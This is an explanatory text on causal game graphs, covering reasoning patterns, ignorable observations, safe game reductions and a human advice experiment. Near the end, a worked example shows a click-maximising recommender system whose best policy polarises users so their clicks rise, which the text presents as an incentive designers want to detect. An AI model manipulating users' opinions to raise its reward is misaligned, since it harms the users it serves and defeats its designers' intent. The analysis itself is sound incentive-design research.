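An agent can care about its decision without relying on any other decision. Bob, in Tree Killer, cares a good deal whether he calls a tree doctor, although he relies on no other decision. An agent can also rely on another decision without caring about its own. Suppose that a seller knows whether a used car is sound or faulty and tells a buyer that it is one or the other, truthfully or not. The buyer gains 4 by buying a sound car, loses 6 by buying a faulty one and gets 0 by walking away. The seller gets 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. What the seller should say depends on how the buyer reacts, and how the buyer should react depends on which cars the seller says it about, so each decision relies on the other. But a sale is worth the same to the seller whether the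 car is sound or faulty, so the seller has the same reason to call it sound either way. A buyer who understands this ignores what the seller says, and then it makes no difference to the seller what it says.

### The four patterns

Pfeffer and Gal found four arrangements of paths, which they call reasoning patterns, that can give an agent a reason to care about its decision. Direct effect involves no other decision. In manipulation, signalling and revealing-denying, the agent's decision affects another agent's decision, which in turn affects the first agent's utility. These three patterns differ in why the other agent would respond.

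The table lists the arrows in the smallest graph for each pattern. The agent in question decides at A and another agent at B. UA and UB are their utilities, C is a chance event, and M is something the other agent observes.

| Pattern | Smallest graph |
|---|---|
| Direct effect | A → UA |
| Manipulation | A → B, A → UB, B → UA, B → UB |
| Signalling | C → A, C → UA, C → UB, A → B, B → UA, B → UB |
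| Revealing-denying | A → M, C → M, M → B, C → UB, B → UA, B → UB |

In larger graphs, a longer path can replace a single arrow. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) gives an algorithm for finding such paths.

Direct effect holds at A if the arrows lead from A to one of the same agent's utility nodes, possibly through chance nodes but not through another decision. Suppose the seller can keep the car in a garage that costs 1, or on the street with a one-in-four risk of a fine of 2. The expected loss is 1 in the garage and 0.5 on the street, so the seller has a reason, unrelated to any buyer, to choose the street.

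Manipulation requires three directed paths: one from A to B with no decision in between, one from B to UA, and one from A to UB that doesn't pass through B. The agent changes what somebody else stands to gain, and that person's response affects the agent. Suppose neither the buyer nor the seller knows the car's condition, and half of all such cars are sound. The buyer expects ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1 and doesn't buy. The seller also has an old roof rack, worth 2 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. With the rack on the car, the buyer expects to gain 1 and buys, so leaving it on is worth 1 to the seller.

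Manipulation in this sense need not be underhand, since this buyer can see the roof rack and is better off with it. The pattern also doesn't have to benefit the manipulator. Alice's decision whether to poison Bob's tree fits the pattern, because a sick tree threatens Bob with a loss, he responds by calling a doctor, and the doctor affects her view. With the numbers used earlier, his response reduces the value of poisoning the tree from 3.32 to 0.56.

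Signalling needs the same two paths from A to B and from B to UA, but information now connects the agent's act to the other agent's payoff. A path leads backwards from A, against an arrow, to a source C and from there to UB, and the other agent's remaining observations do not block it. C must also matter to the agent who sends the signal, so there must be a path from C to UA that does not run through A and that this agent's other observations do not block.

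The talkative seller fails this last condition. Suppose a law imposes a fine of 3 on anyone who sells a faulty car. The seller then loses 2 overall by selling one, and so wants the buyer to buy if the car is sound and walk away if it is not. The buyer wants the same, so the buyer can believe what the seller says. The law adds one arrow to the graph, from the condition of the car to the seller's utility, and the graph now contains the signalling pattern.

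In revealing-denying, the agent controls how much another agent learns, and need not know the information itself. This pattern again requires the paths from A to B and from B to UA. It also requires a third path that follows the arrows out of A, meets an opposing arrow at a collider, M, and continues to UB. The other agent's observations must open this collider and leave the rest of the path open.

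Suppose the seller does not know the condition of the car but can allow a mechanic to inspect it in front of the buyer. M is then the mechanic's verdict, or a blank if there is no inspection. If half of such cars are sound, the buyer never buys without a verdict and buys half of the time with one, so allowing the inspection is worth 0.5 to the seller. If four in five are sound, a buyer without a verdict expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 and always buys. An inspection would then lose the seller one sale in five, so the seller should refuse it. The graph is the same in both cases and shows only that the seller has a reason to consider the inspection, not whether the seller should allow it.

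If any of these paths passes through a decision before reaching a utility node, that decision must be effective too. If buying the car made no difference to the buyer, the seller could not count on any response to a roof rack or an inspection. This makes the definition circular, so Antos and Pfeffer's algorithm starts by treating every decision as effective, then repeatedly rules out those without a pattern until nothing changes. They use the terms slightly differently, calling a decision "motivated" if the agent cares about it and "effective" if it has at least one pattern, but Pfeffer and Gal's theorems imply that these are the same decisions on a given graph.

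Their pseudocode for signalling does not match the conditions above. It starts the backward path at C instead of A, which would miss every case where C has no parents. It also lets the path from C to UA run through A, which would make nearly any observation count as something the agent cares about. Both must be slips. In their own example, a player whose payoff does not depend on a card has no signalling pattern, even though the player sees the card and can tell others about it. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) also makes clear in its verbal definition that the information has to interest both agents.

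### What the worker in the hiring game cares about

The worker's decision about university (D1) has a direct effect, which requires only the arrow D1 → U1, because a degree takes effort. It also has signalling. The degree influences the hiring decision (D2), which affects the worker's payoff. The path D1 ← X → U2 connects the degree to the company's payoff through the worker's temperament (X), and the algorithm observes nothing that blocks this path. Temperament also affects the worker's payoff, along X → U1, because studying is harder for lazy people.

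There is no manipulation, because the only directed path from D1 to U2 runs through the hiring decision. A worker cannot make hiring more profitable for the company by going to university. Revealing-denying is absent too, since the algorithm observes only the degree and the worker cannot control what else it observes.

In the equilibrium where hard workers study and lazy ones do not, the direct effect gives a hard worker a reason not to study, since getting the degree lowers their utility by 1, while signalling gives them a reason to study, since the degree brings a job worth 4. The algorithm's decision has only a direct effect, because nobody acts after it.

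If the company cares about education instead of temperament, D1 → U2 replaces X → U2, and the worker's reason to care about its decision is manipulation instead of signalling. Economists have long argued about whether employers pay for degrees because education makes people more productive (D1 → U2) or because it shows who was already productive (X → U2).

If we restore X → U2 and remove X → U1, a degree lowers every worker's payoff by 1, whatever their temperament. The worker's decision still has a direct effect, but signalling is gone, because every remaining path from temperament to the worker's payoff either runs through D1 or meets a closed collider at U2. If the algorithm hired only graduates, hard and lazy workers would each gain 4 − 1 = 3 by studying. Both would study, so a degree would not indicate temperament. The average applicant would then be worth 0.5 to the company with or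 without a degree, so the algorithm would have no reason to favour graduates, and going to university would only reduce the worker's payoff.

A graph can show signalling even when the signal works poorly. In the version of the game that Hammond and colleagues use, which has the same graph as before, a job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, and a degree subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The company gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. If the algorithm hired only graduates, a lazy worker would gain 5 − 2 = 3 by studying, so hard workers cannot set themselves apart by all going to university. If there are as many hard workers as lazy ones, the game still has an equilibrium in which degrees carry some information. Half of the hard workers study, no lazy worker does, and the algorithm hires every graduate and four in five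 of the others. A hard worker then gets 4 with or without a degree, and a lazy worker gets 4 without one and 3 with one.

### Responding only for a reason

The argument so far assumes that agents respond to what they see only if it is relevant to their own payoffs. Suppose a buyer habitually buys cars from sellers who wear ties, even though ties don't indicate a car's quality. The seller then has a good reason to wear one. But the only relevant path in the graph runs from the tie through the buyer's decision to the seller's payoff, and that path alone doesn't match any of the four patterns. If agents may behave this way, anyone whose action someone else can see may have a reason to care about that action, and we can learn little about incentives from the graph.

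Pfeffer and Gal therefore consider only what they call well-distinguishing strategies, in which an agent acts differently on two observations only if the difference between them matters to its utility. This excludes the buyer's habit, and also a seller who calls a car sound only when it is, despite having nothing to gain from honesty.

With this restriction, they prove two results:

- If all agents play well-distinguishing strategies and an agent cares about a decision, then at least one of the four patterns holds there.
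- If one of the four patterns holds at a decision, then some choice of numbers on that graph makes the agent care about it.

So the search for patterns is a sound and complete test of whether a decision is effective, as long as the assumption about strategies is true. (Antos and Pfeffer call the list of patterns "complete" because it leaves no case out, which is soundness in the sense used for d-separation.)

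There are only four patterns because an agent's act can affect its utility either directly, which is the first pattern, or through another agent's response. The other agent responds only if what it observes is relevant to its own payoff, so there must be an open path from the act to that payoff. If the path follows the arrows all the way, the pattern is manipulation. If it starts along the arrows and reverses direction at a collider, the pattern is revealing-denying. If it starts against an arrow, the pattern is signalling, and the act matters as evidence about a variable upstream of it. Signalling has an extra condition because the act is evidence only if the first agent acts differently depending on that variable, and a well-distinguishing agent does so only if the variable also affects its own payoff.

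Even when a pattern is present in a game, it may not give the agent a reason to care about its decision. For instance, signalling gives nobody a reason to study if even lazy workers earn the company money. Antos and Pfeffer also mention an agent whose best action is the same whatever it knows, so others can learn nothing from what it does.

They add that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, rational agents have no reason to signal or to believe a signal. That is right for mere talk but too strong for acts that are profitable in themselves, as the card game with two bets shows. In equilibrium, agent a bets on every high card and a third of the low ones, and b answers a bet with a bet one time in three. When a bets, the card is high three times out of four, so b learns something from the bet. Agent a would rather keep the card secret but cannot profit from a high card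 without betting on it.

### Whether rational agents ignore what does not concern them

If two actions are tied for best, a rational agent can choose between them on any grounds, including an observation that has no bearing on its payoff. The restriction to well-distinguishing strategies is therefore an assumption beyond rationality, and the hiring game without X → U1 shows how much difference it can make.

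In that game, a degree lowers every worker's payoff by 1. The randomised equilibrium of the original game, in which hard workers study with probability 1/3 and lazy workers never study, is still an equilibrium. Every worker now has an expected payoff of 3 with or without a degree, so nobody can gain by behaving differently. Degrees carry information in this equilibrium, although the signalling pattern is absent. The restriction excludes this equilibrium because hard and lazy workers behave differently without a reason to.

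One possible reason to exclude this equilibrium is that it depends on hard workers who are indifferent about university but go in exactly the right numbers. However, the same behaviour would be an equilibrium in well-distinguishing strategies if a degree cost lazy workers 1.01 instead of 1. They would then get 2.99 with a degree and 3 without, so they would have a reason to stay away. (If it cost them 0.99, they would prefer to study and the equilibrium would collapse.) A hundredth of a point can therefore decide whether a degree counts as a signal in the analysis. Modellers who leave out the arrow from temperament to the worker's payoff are assuming that temperament makes no difference at all to that payoff, but real costs are rarely exactly equal.

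The assumption is also weaker than it may seem. Well-distinguishing strategies allow an agent to respond to an observation that matters only because other agents act on it. For example, a traffic light has no effect on cars, but a driver who knows that others stop at red has a good reason to look at it.

According to both of Antos and Pfeffer's 2008 papers, Pfeffer and Gal also prove that the restriction always leaves at least one Nash equilibrium. This result must assume something like perfect recall, since the version of matching pennies in which Bob forgets his choice has no equilibrium even without the restriction. The restriction can remove equilibria that are better for the players than those that remain, which matters when researchers use the patterns to simplify a game.

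For predicting behaviour, it matters more whether agents really ignore what does not concern them. Antos and Pfeffer consider this a reasonable assumption for computational agents but are unsure about people, who may well pay attention to irrelevant signals. They planned to study the question experimentally, but their later experiment with human players instead tested whether the patterns are useful as advice.

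### Finding reasons in larger games

In small games, most people can find the reasons for a decision without an algorithm. Antos and Pfeffer's search is more useful in games with several stages. In their example, an employer twice offers a worker a price for a task. The employer cannot see whether the worker is a good or a bad type, and the worker chooses between high and low effort. The worker's performance on the first task changes the worker's reputation, which can be high, medium or low, and the employer considers this reputation when making the second offer.

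Some of the patterns the algorithm finds are obvious, such as a higher price inducing more effort. The worker's first choice of effort both manipulates the employer's second offer and signals the worker's type. A bad worker can work hard in the first round to build trust, then take advantage of it in the second.

Other patterns are harder to spot. The employer's first offer can signal to the worker the worker's current reputation. Workers may see no point in making an effort if their reputation is very poor, and no need to if it is excellent, so an employer has an interest in letting a worker of medium reputation know it. The first offer also involves revealing-denying. If the price is so high that every worker makes an effort, the employer learns nothing about the worker's type, so the employer may do better to offer less and risk a badly done task in order to find out whom to trust.

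Antos and Pfeffer point out that they supplied these stories themselves. The algorithm finds only the paths and does not measure how much any reason is worth. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a free Python library that now includes the same search.

Antos and Pfeffer (2011), in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, extend the theory to games whose players have private information and may disagree about what game they are playing. They again find that some pattern exists for every decision an agent has reason to deliberate about. Their example is an intelligence agency whose members collect information, interpret it and pass it on to their superiors. Either none of the members or exactly two of them are secretly working against the agency. Working out which pairs to worry about would normally require computing every equilibrium and comparing it with what the members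 do. Antos and Pfeffer suggest looking instead for members who have manipulation, signalling or revealing-denying, and for the variables each could benefit from falsifying. This method doesn't require exact payoffs, but it can only narrow down the suspects, since a loyal member may also be well placed to mislead the agency.

### An experiment with advice

If the patterns describe real reasons, people should play better after having the patterns explained to them. Antos and Pfeffer (2009), in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games*, tested this with a repeated game between a "principal" and an "agent", which resembles the game between the employer and the worker. They chose a game that is very hard to solve mathematically but easy to understand.

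The two players saw a five-by-five board of coloured squares on their computers. In each round, each player received five random coloured chips, which the other could not see. The principal could give any of their own chips to the agent. The agent could then move from one corner of the board towards a goal in the opposite corner, eight steps away, and had to give up a chip of the right colour for every square. After each round, there was a 10% chance that the game ended; otherwise the same two people played another round.

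The principal got 50 points for each chip kept and 65 for each step the agent moved closer to the goal. Each agent was equally likely to be one of two types, and the principal did not know which. "Goal-lovers" got 20 points per step and another 250 for reaching the goal. "Chip-lovers" got 20 points for every chip they had left. Giving up a chip therefore benefits the principal if it brings the agent one step closer, but a chip-lover would rather keep the chip.

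When Antos and Pfeffer ran their algorithm on the first four rounds of the game, it found five patterns. Each player's choices directly affect that player's own score. The principal manipulates the agent, since more chips allow a goal-lover to get closer to the goal. The agent signals its type to the principal. A goal-lover wants to be recognised, while a chip-lover benefits from moving a little and keeping the principal in doubt. The principal also learns more about the agent for the next round by giving away some chips and watching what happens. This last pattern is revealing-denying with the principal in both roles, which amounts to gathering information.

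Players with access to advice could ask about any transfer or move. They received a short explanation of the patterns and a number of points for each, but no recommended action. For example, a principal saw the points lost by making a transfer, the expected gain from the agent's movement, and the expected gain in the next round from knowing more about the agent. The principal also saw how likely the agent was to be a goal-lover.

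To compute these numbers, Antos and Pfeffer had to make assumptions about how people play. They assumed that players think only about the current round and sometimes make mistakes, choosing an action worth π points with a probability proportional to e^(λπ), with λ = 0.5. Without mistakes, a chip-lover would never move, and a single step would convince the principal that the agent was a goal-lover. (On the game's own scale of 20 points per chip, this formula would make keeping a chip about 22,000 times as likely as spending it, so they presumably used smaller units.)

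Eighteen people took part, ten in one session and eight in another. Half of each group had access to advice throughout. The others had none but knew that some opponents did. Players changed partners and roles between games, so Antos and Pfeffer divided each person's average score in a role by the average score of everyone in that role. Players with advice scored 1.19 on this measure and those without it scored 0.87, a 37% difference that was significant at the 1% level. Players without advice also scored 11% more against each other than against opponents who had it.

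It is not entirely clear which groups the 37% gap is between. In the results section, it is between players with and without access to advice, but in the introduction, it is between players who used the advice and everyone else, including those who could have asked and chose not to. If the introduction is right, part of the gap may be due to differences between people who ask for advice and people who don't.

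The average scores in points give a more uneven picture:

| Player and opponent | Principal | Goal-lover | Chip-lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| With advice, against a player with advice | 297.5 | 20.5 | 130 |
| With advice, against a player without | 605 | 60.5 | 150 |
| Without advice, against a player with advice | 297.5 | 140 | 100 |
| Without advice, against a player without | 295 | 60 | 130 |

Advice raised principals' scores by about 310 points if their opponents had none, but did not raise them if their opponents also had advice. Chip-lovers gained 20 or 30 points. Goal-lovers gained nothing from advice when the principal had none, and when the principal had it, they did much worse with advice than without it. These averages do not show that advice helps players in every role, although Antos and Pfeffer conclude that a player is always better off using it. They acknowledge that advice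 did not generally increase the players' combined scores.

The average of 605 is also puzzling. A principal can earn at most 620 in a round, by giving up three chips to an agent who then reaches the goal. Chip-lovers without advice averaged 100 points against principals with advice, so they ended up with five chips on average. A principal can average at most 325 against such agents. An average of 605 would therefore be possible only if at most one round in twenty involved a chip-lover, but the two types were equally likely. With 18 people spread over the twelve cells of the table, some of the averages may come from very few games.

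Antos and Pfeffer considered whether the advice might have helped just by making people think longer. They kept the text plain and gave everyone the same two minutes per decision. But the group without advice received neither text to read nor the running estimate of the agent's type, which a principal could use without any theory of reasoning patterns. So the experiment cannot separate the value of the explanations from the value of having a computer do the arithmetic.

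## Observations and decisions that can be ignored

The graph of a game can also show which observations an agent can ignore. Researchers first wanted to identify these observations to save computing time. A decision rule has to cover every combination of things the agent may observe, so each extra observation with three possible values triples the rule's length. Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, therefore looked for observations that one can leave out before solving a game. They wrote the paper in 2002, soon after introducing MAIDs.

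An observation is ignorable at a decision if, for any parameters of the graph and any rules at the other decisions, the agent has an optimal rule that does not use it. Let U be the agent's utility nodes downstream of decision D. A set of observations X is ignorable at D exactly when D and the agent's other observations at D d-separate X from U.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give an example with a single agent. A program recommends how many calories a person should eat. The best answer depends on how active the person is, which the program cannot measure. It sees a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of the distance walked, which the tracker derives from the step count alone. The path from the estimate to the person's fitness is

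estimate ← step count ← activity → fitness

and the program's knowledge of the step count blocks it, so the estimate is ignorable. The step count is not, because nothing the program observes blocks the rest of the path. Everitt and colleagues call ignorable observations "nonrequisite", and much of the later work on incentives uses that word.

### Smaller games with the same solutions

Removing an information edge limits what an agent's rule can depend on, but it doesn't change the payoffs of the policy profiles that remain possible. An equilibrium of the full game that doesn't use the removed observation is therefore still an equilibrium of the smaller game, since the agents have fewer alternatives there.

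An equilibrium of the smaller game is not always an equilibrium of the full game. Suppose that in the hiring game a degree adds 1 to a hard worker's payoff instead of subtracting 1. In the smaller game, where the algorithm can't see who has a degree, there is an equilibrium in which hard workers get degrees, lazy workers don't, and the algorithm hires everybody, which earns the company 0.5 on average. This is not an equilibrium of the full game, because the algorithm could then hire only graduates and raise the average to 1.5.

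Milch and Koller call a reduction safe if every Nash equilibrium of the smaller game is also a Nash equilibrium of the full game. If the graph doesn't specify probabilities and payoffs, this must hold for every choice of them.

Milch and Koller use a story about a movie star and a robot to show an odd feature of deciding what can safely be removed when there are several agents. The robot is a fan and wants to eat at the same restaurant as the star, who finds the robot disconcerting and wants to avoid it. They choose between two restaurants at the same time, and both can see which has the prettier sign, although neither cares about signs.

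The star cannot ignore the sign. The path sign → robot's choice → star's utility is open, because the robot may be going to the restaurant with the prettier sign, in which case the star should go to the other one. For the same reason, the robot cannot ignore the sign as long as the star might use it.

Removing only one of the two edges would be unsafe. Suppose each restaurant is equally likely to have the prettier sign, and only the robot can see which one does. If the robot always goes to the restaurant with the prettier sign and the star picks a restaurant at random, neither can do better, so this is an equilibrium. But a star who could see the signs would avoid the robot every time.

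Removing both edges is safe. Without the sign, each of them goes to each restaurant with probability ½. If only one of them could see the sign again, it would not help, because the other's choice no longer depends on it. Random choice is also the only equilibrium in the full game. They can therefore ignore the sign if both do so, but neither could safely ignore it alone.

### Removing edges or adding them back

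There are two ways to search for a safe reduction. The older one, developed for single agents, removes ignorable edges one decision at a time until none is left. It has to repeat the test because each removal can make another observation ignorable.

Milch and Koller illustrate this with an example in which the star no longer minds the robot and wants only the best food. The robot knows which restaurant has the better food but cares only about eating with the star. The star does not know which has the better food but sees where the robot goes before choosing. Both can see the signs.

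The robot can ignore its knowledge of the food, because the star can't see the food and can act on it only by watching the robot. Once the edge from the food to the robot is gone, the star can learn nothing about the food from the robot's choice, so it can ignore both the robot and the signs. Since the star ignores the signs, the robot can ignore them too, which leaves no information edges.

In the game with the star who avoids the robot, this method cannot remove either edge from the sign, because neither is ignorable while the other is there. Milch and Koller therefore propose working in the opposite direction, starting with no information edges. At each decision, their algorithm restores everything the agent could originally observe, then keeps only what is not ignorable. It stops when a complete round adds nothing. In the game with the signs, it never adds an edge.

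The second method can save a lot of work. In an extended version of the road-building game, each owner sees every building further north on both sides of the road, not just the two nearest. If each variable has three values, an owner in the kth row must consider 2(k − 1) buildings and one piece of private information, so there are 3²ᵏ⁻¹ possible situations. That is 243 in the third row and about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ in the seventeenth.

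Two owners who face each other across the road see the same buildings, and each wants to predict what the other will build. As with the sign, neither can ignore a distant building as long as the other might respond to it, so considering one decision at a time removes no edges here.

Starting without edges works much better. In the first round, the algorithm gives the western owner in row 2 back their private information and the view of the building directly to the north. It then gives the eastern owner back their private information and the views of both buildings in row 1, because the western building helps to predict what the western owner will do. Now that the eastern owner responds to the eastern building in row 1, the western owner also has a reason to look at it, so the algorithm adds that edge in the second round. In the third round it adds nothing. No owner needs to see further than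 one row north, so each faces at most 3³ = 27 situations. The result is the original road-building game, which Koller and Milch had already solved for 34 owners.

A set of edges is stable if none of its edges is ignorable and no missing edge is worth restoring. Milch and Koller prove that the first method always leaves the largest stable set and the second always leaves the smallest. If the relevance graph has no cycles, as with a single agent who has sufficient recall, both methods leave the same set.

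Both proofs of safety assume that every agent has sufficient recall, meaning that no agent's own decisions rely on one another in a cycle. Milch and Koller show why this assumption is needed with the example of a forgetful movie star. He wants to avoid the robot tonight, but he also gets some utility from choosing the same restaurant again next week, when he won't remember where he went. Unlike the robot, he knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team. He could go to that restaurant both times, which would keep his choices consistent without letting the robot predict them. But using this knowledge on one night is pointless unless he also uses it on the other, so the second method removes both edges.

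In the reduced game, it is not an equilibrium for everyone to choose at random each night, although Milch and Koller say it is the only one. It fails their own definition. Suppose avoiding the robot is worth 2 to the star and being consistent is worth 1. Against a robot that chooses at random, the star earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 by choosing at random each night and 1 + 1 = 2 by always going to the restaurant on the left. The robot would then go left too, and the star would want to switch. The reduced game has no equilibrium, for the same reason that the matching-pennies game in which Bob forgets his choice has none. The example still shows that the condition is needed, since removing the edges turned a game that had a solution into one that has none.

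The reductions so far were meant to help a computer. *A Graphical method for simplifying Bayesian Games* (Thwaites and Smith, 2017) considers players who simplify a game for themselves. All of them know the graph, but they do not know one another's exact payoffs. In the paper's example, the provider of a website that radicalises people plays against a government department, and each side makes two decisions. When the department makes its second decision, whether to arrest a visitor to the site, it has observed six things with two possible values each, so it may be in any of 64 situations. Only two of these observations are relevant to its payoff, namely whether a radical group has stepped up its cooperation with the provider and what the provider has just posted, so the department needs to distinguish only four situations. The provider can work this out without knowing what an arrest is worth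 to the department, and can then conclude that its own post need depend only on how the radical group behaved.

Some of Thwaites and Smith's further steps do use payoffs. The provider believes that nothing later matters if the group breaks off contact. This belief simplifies the game again, but the department may not share it, so the two sides can end up with different simplified games.

### Dropping decisions as well

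Pruning edges keeps every decision in the game. The algorithm that Antos and Pfeffer published in 2008 also drops decisions about which the agent has no reason to care. It alternates between two phases:

1. Turn every decision that has none of the four reasoning patterns into a chance node where all actions are equally likely, and remove the edges into it, until every remaining decision has a pattern.
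2. Prune the information edges by Milch and Koller's second method, starting with none and adding back those the agents need.

The algorithm repeats its two phases until neither changes anything, because a change in one can make further changes possible in the other. Making a decision random may block the paths that made an observation useful, and removing an edge can eliminate a reasoning pattern. Antos and Pfeffer show that the order of the steps does not affect the result and that the running time is at most proportional to D²N²E, for a graph with D decisions, N nodes and E edges. They also prove that every equilibrium of the simplified game, with random choice at the dropped decisions, is an equilibrium of the full game. The condition about recall applies here too, since the second phase is Milch and Koller's.

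One example is a card game with three players, A, B and C. The card is high, medium or low, with equal probability. A and C see the card, and each tells B one of the three values, truthfully or not. B then guesses its value.

- A gets 10 if B guesses "high", 5 for "medium" and 1 for "low", whatever the card is.
- B gets 30 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.
- C gets 30 if the value C named differs from B's guess and 0 otherwise.

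The game tree has to branch on the card, both messages and the guess, so it has 3⁴ = 81 leaves. Solving the game in components does not help, because all three decisions rely on one another.

Antos and Pfeffer explain the simplification as follows. A does not care what the card is, so A has no reason to let the message depend on it, and B has no reason to listen to A. The card could have mattered to C only through A's influence on B, so C has no use for it either. B then has no reason to listen to C.

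On the graph, the steps happen in a slightly different order. The card is also connected to A's payoff through C's message and B's guess, which is enough for signalling as long as C can see the card. The first phase should therefore keep A's decision. But the second phase starts with no information edges, so neither message depends on the card and B can learn nothing from them. No single player gains by restoring an edge, and in the next round A's decision no longer has a pattern.

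This leaves two small games, as Antos and Pfeffer describe. In one, B guesses a card without any information about it, and in the other, C tries to name a different value from B's guess. Each has nine leaves. With ten players of C's type instead of one, the full tree would have 3¹³ leaves, about 1.6 million, while the simplified version would have eleven trees with nine leaves each.

### Equilibria that the smaller game lacks

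Every solution of the smaller game produced by a safe reduction is also a solution of the full game. However, the reduction can remove some of the full game's solutions, including ones that are good for everyone.

The game with the food-loving star is Milch and Koller's example. Suppose the star gets 1 for eating the better food, the robot gets 1 for eating with the star, and each restaurant is equally likely to have the better food. In the full game, the robot can go wherever the food is better and the star can follow. Both then get 1 every time, the most they can get. In the reduced game, nobody's choice can depend on the food, so the star gets ½ on average in every equilibrium. The robot can still get 1 if the star always goes to the same restaurant.

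The algorithm first removed the edge for the robot's knowledge of the food. The test for removal checks only whether the robot would lose by ignoring the food while the star goes on following as before. It would not, because a robot can eat anywhere if it knows that the star will follow. But a star who knew that the robot ignored the food would have no reason to follow. This problem cannot arise with a single agent, because removing such edges one after another never lowers the utility that a lone agent can attain, as *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) explains.

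Antos and Pfeffer also give an example of a lost equilibrium in their card game, but some of the payoffs they print do not follow from the rules. In the solution they keep, everyone chooses at random. On average, A then gets (10 + 5 + 1)/3 = 16/3, B gets 30/3 = 10, and C, who differs from B two times in three, gets 20. They print 17/3 for A. In a variant of the game in their other 2008 paper, A gets 2 instead of 1 for a guess of "low", which would give 17/3.

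In the equilibrium described as lost, A always says "high", B always believes A, and C names "medium" or "low". B loses nothing by believing A, since any guess is as good as another when the messages contain no information.

| Equilibrium | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 16/3 | 10 | 20 |
| A says "high", B believes it | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| C's message encodes the card | 16/3 | 30 | 30 |

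C gets 30 in the second row, not the 20 that Antos and Pfeffer print, because C's message always differs from B's guess there. They are right that nobody is worse off in this equilibrium than under random choice, but the same payoffs are possible after the simplification, which removes only the conversation between A and B. In the small game about the card, B can guess "high" every time, since all guesses are equally good, and C can respond by naming something else. This is an equilibrium of the simplified game, again with payoffs of 10, 10 and 30.

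The third row shows a more serious loss. C says "medium" when the card is high, "low" when it is medium and "high" when it is low. B knows the code, so B always guesses correctly and gets 30, the most B can get. C also gets 30, and would get the same for any message, because B always decodes a message into a value different from the one it names. A's message has no effect. In the simplified game, B can never get more than 10.

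Milch and Koller's second method can also delete equilibria in which every agent has a good reason for what it does. For example, two drivers meet at a crossing where a traffic light shows green to one and red to the other, and each driver gets green half of the time. A driver gets 1 for crossing while the other waits, 0 for waiting and −9 for a collision. If both obey the light, each gets ½ on average and would do worse by ignoring it. The first method keeps both edges from the light, but the second removes them because the light is useless to a driver if the other can't see it. Without the light, no equilibrium lets both drivers gain, since either the same driver always goes first or both cross with probability 1/10 and get 0 on average.

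Game theorists call this use of a shared signal a correlated equilibrium. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests language-model agents in games without a shared signal and notes that having one can raise joint payoffs. Antos and Pfeffer's algorithm prunes edges by the second method. Because the drivers' strategies are well-distinguishing, the algorithm can remove equilibria that the theory of reasoning patterns allows.

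### Having no reason in one equilibrium and a reason in another

Losing some equilibria during simplification may be acceptable to someone who only wants to solve the game. This loss matters more for incentive analysis, which aims to identify what an agent has no reason to do. If simplification removes an observation or a decision, there is an equilibrium in which the agent does not need it, but the agent may need it in other equilibria.

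An edge that is ignorable in the original graph supports a stronger conclusion than one that becomes ignorable only after other edges are removed. The robot's knowledge of the food passes the test on the original graph, so the robot would lose nothing by ignoring the food whatever the other agents do, even in the equilibrium where the star follows. The star's view of the robot becomes ignorable only after that first edge is removed, and in the same equilibrium the star would lose ½ by not looking. Results from later stages of the simplification assume that the other agents have already stopped using what the algorithm removed, so to rule out that an agent depends on some information, one should apply the test to the original graph.

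Results about decisions need similar care, because Pfeffer and Gal proved theirs only for well-distinguishing strategies. In a later summary, Antos and Pfeffer (2011) omit this condition and state that an agent's choice has no effect on its utility if the decision has none of the four patterns. The card game without C is a counterexample. A's decision has none of the patterns in that game, even on the full graph. But if B believes whatever A says, which does not reduce B's utility, A gets 10 for saying "high" and 1 for saying "low".

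The surviving equilibria can still include empty threats, which weakens the argument that they are the ones to expect. In the taxi game, the second taxi needs its only observation, so there is nothing to remove. This leaves the equilibrium in which the second taxi threatens to stop at the expensive hotel whatever it observes. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the surviving equilibria are probably what economists call Markov perfect equilibria, in which agents respond only to information relevant to their payoffs. This cannot be right in general, because Markov perfection also excludes empty threats.

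A better argument is that some of the lost equilibria are fragile. The robot gains nothing by checking the food, so if checking lowered its utility by even 0.01, it would stop, and the star would no longer have a reason to follow. But the star would gladly give the robot more than that to keep checking. Milch and Koller suggest a stricter criterion, under which an agent's observation would be ignorable only if neither that agent nor any other would mind it being ignored. The robot's observation of the food would not be ignorable, because the star would mind. They left the formal definition of this criterion to future work.

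## Incentives to know, respond to and control a variable

The four reasoning patterns concern an agent's interest in its own decision. The same graphs can also show whether an agent has an incentive to know, respond to or influence any other variable, such as a user's opinions or an applicant's temperament. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define four such incentives for one agent making one decision. They assume that every arrow represents a causal effect and give a sound and complete graphical test for each incentive.

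One of their examples is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and tries to get as many clicks as possible. Before it chooses, it sees a model's guess about the user's opinions. The posts may change these opinions, and the clicks depend on the posts and on the changed opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they do not want the system to polarise users so that their clicks become more predictable. The graph has these arrows:

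- original opinions → model's guess → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions ← posts
- posts → clicks ← influenced opinions

The paper gives no numbers, so suppose that half of all users lean left, the other half lean right, and the model guesses correctly 80% of the time. The system can show 10 left-wing posts, 10 right-wing posts or a mixture. A moderate user clicks on 5 posts if all 10 are from their own side, 4 if they are mixed and 1 if all 10 are from the other side. However, seeing 10 posts from their own side polarises the user, who then clicks on 8 of them. The system's best policy is to show 10 posts from the side the model guesses, which gets 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6 clicks on average.

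### Knowing a variable and responding to it

The value of information of a variable is how much the agent's highest attainable expected utility rises if it observes the variable before deciding. Without the model's guess, the system's best policy would be to show everyone posts from the same side, which would average ½ × 8 + ½ × 1 = 4.5 clicks. The guess raises the average to 6.6, so it is worth 2.1 clicks. Seeing the user's true opinions as well would raise the average to 8, so this would be worth another 1.4.

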